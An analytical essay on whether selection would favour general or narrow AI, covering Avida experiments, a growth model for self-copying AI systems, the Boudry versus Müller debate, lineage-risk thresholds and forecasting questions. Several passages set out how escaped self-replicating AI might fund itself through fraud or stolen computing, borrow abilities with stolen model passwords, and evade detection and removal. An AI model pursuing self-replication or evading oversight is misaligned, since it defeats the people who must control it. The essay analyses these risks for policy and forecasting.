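In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used a different platform, Avida, to study how complex abilities evolve. Programs in Avida can't run one another's code. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself, but a program earned extra processing time if it performed any of nine logical operations on numbers. The two easiest each doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and marks where they match, multiplied it by 32.

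EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers then rewarded only EQU in 50 more populations, and it evolved in none of them. Even a 32-fold reward had no effect, because no program got close enough to EQU by chance to receive it. When simpler operations were also rewarded, programs kept code that they could later reuse to perform EQU.

Lenski and colleagues gave each program a basic ration of processing time in proportion to its length, so long programs didn't have the handicap that long RNA molecules had in Spiegelman's tubes. They also chose which operations to reward with extra processing time. Avida is therefore partly a breeder scenario, although nobody picked out individual programs to copy. It shows what sort of environment rewards complex abilities, but not how often such environments arise on their own.

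A later experiment needed less help from the researchers. In 2014 Luis Zaman and colleagues added parasites to Avida. A parasite could infect a host only if it performed at least one of the same operations as the host, so a host could escape by switching to an operation that its parasites hadn't evolved. Populations with parasites evolved to perform more complex operations than populations without them, because complexity helped hosts avoid infection.

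*The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* reports that, among simulated creatures that evolved over 60,000 generations, the minimum complexity needed to reach a given level of fitness rose with that level. The researchers measured complexity by how a creature's control network processed information. But they had set the creatures a task that needed some complexity, whereas in Spiegelman's tubes the fittest molecules were among the simplest.

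### When general ability would pay

In these experiments, an ability lasted only if it brought in resources or prevented removal enough to outweigh its disadvantages. *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* gives a similar account of animals, in which intelligence is a net benefit when threats, scarcity or competition are severe enough.

For an AI system that pays for its own computing, we can write this as

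growth = (income − running cost) / cost of a copy − removal rate

with everything measured per day. Here is an invented example:

| | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Income per day | $12 | $60 |
| Running cost per day | $2 | $40 |
| Cost of starting a copy | $100 | $400 |
| Chance of removal per day | 4% | 2% |
| Growth per day | 6% | 3% |

The general system makes twice the profit and survives twice as long, but it multiplies half as fast because each copy costs four times as much. After 100 days, one narrow system has become about 339 and one general system about 19. The general system would multiply faster than the narrow one if it could earn $76 a day, which would raise its growth to 7 per cent. It would also do so if better security software raised the narrow system's chance of removal to 8 per cent, cutting the narrow system's growth to 2 per cent.

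In practice, larger models take longer to send and need more hardware to run. At one byte per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes about 67 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and needs several expensive processors. A model with 3 billion parameters takes 24 seconds and fits on a laptop. The difference in sending time may not matter much if finding a suitable machine takes days, but the smaller model could run on far more machines, because laptops greatly outnumber clusters of expensive processors.

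A self-copying system with general ability could earn money by taking whichever job pays best, but it would have to compete with AI companies that sell the same kind of work, buy computing power in bulk and don't have to hide. A self-copying system might do better at work that these companies refuse, such as fraud, or by stealing its computing power. Neither necessarily requires a wide range of abilities. A program that does one kind of fraud well may earn more per dollar of computing than one that can also do other jobs.

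Defences could also select for general ability. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape that control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. However, resistance to one antibiotic can require only a single gene, and if every machine has the same defence, one trick is enough to get past all of them. In January 2003, a 376-byte worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, by exploiting one flaw in Microsoft's database software. Slammer didn't evolve, but it shows that a tiny program can spread widely without any intelligence.

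Patching that one flaw was enough to stop Slammer. A general system would have an advantage where defences varied from machine to machine and changed often, because it could work out a new method each time. But a narrow system that could break into only one machine in ten would still spread faster than a general one that could break into all of them, if it could try more than ten times as many machines in the same time.

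Varied defences could also produce many kinds of specialist, each suited to one kind of machine. *General intelligence requires rethinking exploration* suggests that trying to evolve general intelligence by letting problems and agents grow more complex together might likewise produce a large population of specialists. The paper therefore proposes a different process that would produce a single generalist.

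### Inherited and borrowed intelligence

The first AI systems to copy themselves would probably keep much of the breadth their developers gave them for a while, even if it gave them no advantage. Spiegelman's RNA could lose its genes because copying errors sometimes left out a stretch and the shorter molecule could still be copied. Copying a model file normally produces no errors, and deleting most of a model's parameters at random would ruin it. To shrink, a system would have to distil or compress itself deliberately, which takes skill and computing power.

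A reader of Boudry's essay makes a similar point about temperament. Feral dogs still have short jaws and wag their tails, because they descend from animals that people bred. People have likewise bred every existing AI system, so any that escaped would start with traits that people had selected.

But AI systems could change much faster than dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give several reasons, according to The Brighter Side of News. A system could pass on what it had learned, or take an adapter from another lineage, as bacteria pick up resistance genes from one another. It could also search public code for something useful instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. This last possibility weakens the lesson of Avida, because programs there had to build EQU out of parts that were already rewarded, while an AI system could copy the finished part from someone else's work.

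A system that copies itself might not need general ability if it could borrow it from another system. A small program could carry a stolen password for a commercial model and send its hard problems there, much as Tierra's parasites used their neighbours' copying code. The program could then act as if it were general while staying small and using little computing power. Selection among self-copying programs would favour narrow ones, while people would still be selecting the general model that the programs depended on. However, the model's owner could cancel the password, and the program would then lose the abilities it had borrowed.

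### Would feral systems face defenders?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that nobody centrally controls the breeding of open models. The models are easy to copy and alter, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions succeed. Even if a company selects for docility, people who adapt its model may select for holding users' attention or getting past filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, done by many people, which is how most dogs and crops arose. Thousands of medieval farmers made their own choices without any plan, and their different tastes made breeds diverge. By the same reasoning, breeders with different aims should produce many kinds of AI, some of them narrow and some harmful.

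Boudry thinks that AI systems will probably copy themselves in the wild eventually, through accident or malice, and that they would be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He expects obedient AI systems to help people find and remove the wild ones. He thinks this would threaten humanity's survival only if a rogue system improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

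In the worked example, defenders could succeed without catching every copy. The narrow system makes new copies at 10 per cent a day, so its numbers fall if defenders remove 12 per cent a day. But if defenders remove only 9 per cent a day of a variant that is harder to detect, that variant would grow by 1 per cent a day and eventually replace the others. Defenders would then have to adapt, and Boudry's optimism depends on them adapting at least as fast as the feral systems. His comparison with computer viruses is weakest on this point, because most viruses change only when a person rewrites them.

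Boudry also made his case in a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that, because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion. That goes further than the declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures. Requiring a person's approval before an AI system can rent servers might count as cost-effective. But they demand central control of all AI reproduction, which the press release says must be "absolute and complete". Such control would be far more expensive, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply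 it to open models that people have already downloaded.

Their point about testing is stronger. As AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by what they do, without understanding how they work, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, but people should expect about ten failures if they use it a million times. Breeders can't select against a fault they never see, so domestication could go wrong even if no AI system copied itself.

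Müller and colleagues also note that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, which they say isn't a result of evolution but could allow an ecosystem to form. Their original paper compared the danger to a "Wuhan moment". Boudry thought this overblown, since the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have bred AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was that scientists already knew before the pandemic how such viruses reach people, and that stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

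The two sides disagree mostly about how close an ecosystem scenario is and how much to do before it arrives. Boudry agrees that self-replicating AI agents should probably be illegal. Neither side has shown that general systems would be the ones to spread if such agents escaped.

### Measuring whether a system can become a lineage

A ban would need some way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system, together with the software around it, for five properties:

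- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or adapters persist and pass to later versions.
- Something makes those versions differ, such as fine-tuning, merging or rewriting its own code.
- Some versions do better than others, whether by scoring well on benchmarks, attracting users or evading removal.
- It can act on the world through web browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's procedures.

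They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry and to meet fixed conditions before releasing it. For example, the system couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, and its developers would have to be able to revoke any variant and pass shutdown tests specified in advance.

A system either meets each of these conditions or doesn't, so they don't measure how close it is to spreading by itself. A better measure would be the average number of copies each instance makes before someone removes it, similar to the average number of people each patient infects in epidemiology. In the worked example, the narrow system makes a copy every 10 days on average and lasts 25 days, while the general system makes one every 20 days and lasts 50, so each makes 2.5 copies. Both would spread because this is above 1, but the narrow system would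 spread twice as fast.

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask both how capable a system is and whether it can become a lineage. A large general model that can't start new instances or keep changes would have few of the five properties, however well it did on intelligence tests, while a small program with one good way of breaking into other people's computers could have all of them.

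## How does the answer change forecasts of AI?

Organisations that collect forecasts of "human-level AI" ask several different questions. A huge collection of narrow machines would satisfy some of them, while others require a single system that can do everything on a list. Whether selection favours general AI matters much more for forecasts of the second kind.

### The wording of the questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Different machines could do different tasks, so a collection of narrow systems would qualify if they covered every task between them. Respondents were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the machines wouldn't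 have to be in use. The combined answers of 1,714 researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50 per cent date was 2060.

AI Impacts asked other participants about the full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2116, 69 years later than the first group's date. This is odd, because occupations are made of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Perhaps people who picture a whole job remember the work of coordinating its tasks. But the wording changed the answer by about 70 years, so neither date deserves much confidence.

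HLMI may also depend on breadth more than it seems to, because the machines have to be cheaper than people, and rare tasks can't repay the cost of building a narrow model. If building the model costs $2 million, as in the earlier example, and a person charges $20 each time, the task has to come up 100,000 times before the model is cheaper. This assumes that the cost of building the machine counts, which the definition leaves open.

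*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, requires one system to pass several tests, so a collection of narrow machines can't satisfy it. A copy with the same title on Manifold, a prediction market, repeats the requirement for "a single unified software system". The system must hold a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, with judges who try to catch it out. It must also answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. Joining separate narrow systems together for the tests isn't enough. For example, the system should be able to talk about the car while building it.

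A weaker Metaculus question also requires a single system to pass every test, but the tests are easier, and include an older conversation contest, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game. Separate programs have passed versions of several of these, so the date the question resolves depends heavily on whether one program can pass them all and whether anyone tests it.

The abbreviation HLMI has changed its meaning too. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, defined it as a machine intelligence able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That suggests a single broad system, but a much less capable one than AI Impacts asks about. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used it for machines that could do every task. The 352 researchers in that survey gave a 50% chance of reaching this within 45 years.

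Two accounts of what appears to be the same 2025 survey differ on what HLMI covers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and takes HLMI to include robotics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the same median date but describes HLMI as covering only cognitive tasks.

| Question | Must one system do it all? | Middle estimate |
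|---|---|---|
| Most professions, 2012–13 survey | Apparently | 2040–2050 |
| Every task, 2023 survey | No | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 2023 survey | No | 2116 |
| Every task, 2025 survey | No | 2030 |
| Weaker Metaculus question, July 2026 | Yes | August 2028 |
| Stronger Metaculus question, July 2026 | Yes | October 2032 |

The Metaculus dates come from the site's question list. In October 2025, the forecast for the stronger question was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045.

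The Metaculus questions require breadth, yet their dates are earlier than almost all the others. But passing a few tests is much easier than doing every task, and different people answered the questions, so the earlier dates don't show that forecasters think breadth is easy. Measuring how much difference breadth makes would require asking the same people when separate systems will, between them, pass all the Metaculus tests and when a single system will. If selection favours narrow systems, the gap between those two dates should be large.

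### One general design or many small contributions?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI might overtake people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and some later exchanges. Both men expected AI to have broad abilities eventually, but they disagreed about where the breadth would come from.

Yudkowsky thought powerful AI would come from a good general design. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people make far better tools than chimpanzees. He expected that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, and compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement yields about 1,667 in total (1 ÷ 0.0006) and then progress stops. If it leads to 1.0006 more, there is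 no limit. He therefore expected such an AI either to stall or to leave people far behind within weeks or even hours.

Hanson thought broad ability would come mostly from accumulated knowledge and computing power, with many people contributing small improvements. He compared a mind to a city, which works well because people have got thousands of details right. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly worth more than all the others. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand so that a computer would eventually know enough to learn for itself. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent.

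*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Hanson's predictions have probably done a little better. Yudkowsky had suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a person's, but progress has taken enormous amounts of computing power. Some readers thought the review was too kind to Hanson. One argued that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied a lot of custom engineering for each skill, which isn't how language models were developed.

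Yudkowsky and Hanson both seem to have been partly right about breadth. Developers train today's general models with one fairly simple design, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the models need a vast amount of content, as Hanson said, though they learn it from text without anyone entering it by hand. Their success doesn't settle whether an AI could improve itself as suddenly as Yudkowsky feared.

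### Armstrong's doubts about general intelligence

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that people worried about AI might be overestimating how likely general systems were. Researchers had been expecting general intelligence since the 1950s, but their successes had been narrow. Programs had won at chess and the quiz show Jeopardy!, and self-driving cars could do little besides drive. Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible, but argued that this record should lower our expectations.

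He illustrated the idea by scoring systems from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplying the three scores to get a system's power. Suppose these three systems take equal effort to build:

| Social, spatial and scientific scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses, but the specialist is still more powerful because improving one ability is so much easier than improving three. Armstrong also assumed that specialists combine badly. If joining a social specialist to a spatial one gave scores of only 21, 21 and 5, the combined AI would have a power of 2,205, less than the social specialist alone. He concluded that the most dangerous AI might have only minimal general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

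Wei Dai, who took part in the discussion, objected that people can become chemical engineers or programmers, although evolution never produced a species specialised for either job. If a general mind that learns a speciality is a poor way to get a specialist, Dai asked, why hadn't narrower species already filled those niches? Armstrong replied that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot. That may be true, but it also suggests that a little generality is very valuable.

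Armstrong's example depends on how much effort each system takes. A generalist that scored 14 on all three scales for the same effort would have a power of 2,744 and beat every system in the table. Language models have since made breadth much easier to achieve than the record up to 2014 suggested, so his doubt about general systems now looks less justified. The example still fits tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

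### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the most detailed forecast of a world without a single general agent. He expected AI to provide a growing range of services, each with a limited job, including one that develops new services. Someone who needed a system to design bridges would ask the development service to build it, and that system wouldn't need to be able to build other AI systems. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, although no single service would have to. In a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that the comprehensive range of services takes the place of the generality in AGI.

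His argument assumes that AI will gradually automate all human tasks. These include the tasks of AI research, so progress will speed up without any system having to modify itself. He also thought buyers would have little reason to want a general agent once they could get every service separately.

Drexler distinguished a system's knowledge from the tasks it performs. A translation service might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but use it only to translate. By the definitions used here, that would be a narrow system with broad knowledge. Training a system on a wide range of subjects therefore doesn't have to make it general.

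OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, he reviewed his forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He wrote that his general model fitted reality quite well, but admitted that he had "envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services". Instead, one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

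Much of the rest of what Drexler predicted came true. Developers tune general models for particular jobs, agents use separate tools, and laboratories use AI to make training data for other AI. Drexler thinks this shows how generality makes specialisation easier. He hadn't expected companies to also sell the general models themselves, so that the same customer could use one model for both contracts and recipes. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single system would be too complex. He also conceded that companies would probably develop general agents despite what he saw as their limited value.

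His framework is hard to refute because he defines services by what they do, regardless of how developers build them. ChatGPT could count as a general assistance service, in which case even a world with only one AI system would fit the framework. The claim that separate specialised systems would provide the services was easier to test and was only partly right.

### Who would pay for an earlier date?

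AI Impacts asks about feasibility, but what is feasible in 2035 depends partly on what people pay for before then. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound in Concorde from 1976 to 2003 and stopped because too few people would pay what it cost. By contrast, people reached the Moon in 1969 because one government was willing to pay for it.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a human-level general system needs another $1 trillion of research and computing. If companies spend $50 billion a year on it, they will need 20 years. If that spending grows by 30 per cent a year because broad systems sell well, they will finish during the eighth year. Demand for breadth brings the date forward by more than a decade, even though the technical problem is the same. If buyers switched to narrow systems that cost less, spending on the general one could shrink, which could delay it by as much.

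The laboratories themselves could be a very large buyer, because they want AI that can do AI research. In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected the company to have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as the target and said it had already built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Anthropic reported the same month that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both companies relied on their own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

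Other results are less impressive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that doing experiments is currently easier for AI than judging their worth.

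Laboratories have a strong reason to pay for AI that can choose research questions and judge results. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for engineering and two for choosing the question and judging the results. If AI made the engineering instantaneous, the project would be five times faster, and further improvements in engineering wouldn't help. Halving the remaining two days would make it ten times faster than it was originally. Laboratory managers do the selecting in this case, by running more instances of the model that speeds up their research and reusing its recipe for the next one.

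It isn't clear that automating AI research would select for breadth. Drexler's examples of automated research include programs that search for better network designs and training algorithms. People define what to search, and the program tries the options and measures the results. That is a narrow skill with a clear score, as in chess. But Drexler also says a development service must interpret requests, ask for clarification and model human concerns. A system that improves a model's medical answers has to know, or find out, what a good medical answer looks like.

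Research on AI probably requires broader abilities than programming contests do, but not human-level ability at everything. A laboratory could find a system very useful if it designed excellent experiments, even if it would be bad at managing a shop. Any other abilities the system kept from a general base model would be by-products.

Automated research could even increase the number of narrow systems by making specialists very cheap to build. Machines might then together be able to do every task, which is the milestone AI Impacts asks about, years before any single system passed all the tests in the Metaculus question.

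### Predictions that could turn out wrong

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that it was painful to find clear predictions in 700 pages of debate. The table shows what three views of selection imply through 2029. The cut-offs are rough because few people who hold these views have given figures.

| What to check | Buyers select for breadth | Narrow systems spread better | General base models, narrow derivatives |
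|---|---|---|---|
| The six busiest models on OpenRouter (all general in June 2026) | At least five are general | At least three are built for one kind of work | At least five are general |
| The largest training run at any laboratory | A general model | A model for one field | A general model |
| What large companies use for their most frequent language tasks | Mostly general models without tuning | Mostly narrow models with no general parent | Mostly models tuned or distilled from general ones |
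| Customers offered an equally good, equally cheap model that does only their main task | Most keep the general one | Most switch | Most switch for repeated work and keep the general one for the rest |
| The Metaculus tests | One system passes them all soon after separate systems have | Separate systems pass them all, but no single system does for years | A general system passes by calling on narrow ones, and people argue about whether it is unified |

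The first two rows can't distinguish the first view from the third, because under both views general models should dominate where people choose base models or send varied requests. The third row can distinguish them, but someone would have to survey companies, which rarely publish what they run internally. The fourth row is the earlier test of whether buyers want breadth for its own sake, and a company with many customers could run it fairly cheaply.

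Forecasts about automated research need separate checks. If OpenAI meets its target, independent researchers should be accepting work from its system by March 2028, without people having to step in partway through to save the projects. If this work requires broad ability, the systems laboratories use for it should also keep improving at unrelated tasks. If a narrow research skill is enough, a model tuned for AI research should do that research as well as a general model that cost much more to train, even while falling behind it on other tasks.

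Yudkowsky's argument also suggests that once an AI can make large improvements to its own design, one project could pull far ahead of all the others in weeks. Hanson instead expects improvements to spread between competitors, so the leader's advantage should stay modest. A simple way to compare these forecasts would be to measure how long a second laboratory takes to match the leader's best model, though this would require tests on which the leading models don't already score near the maximum.
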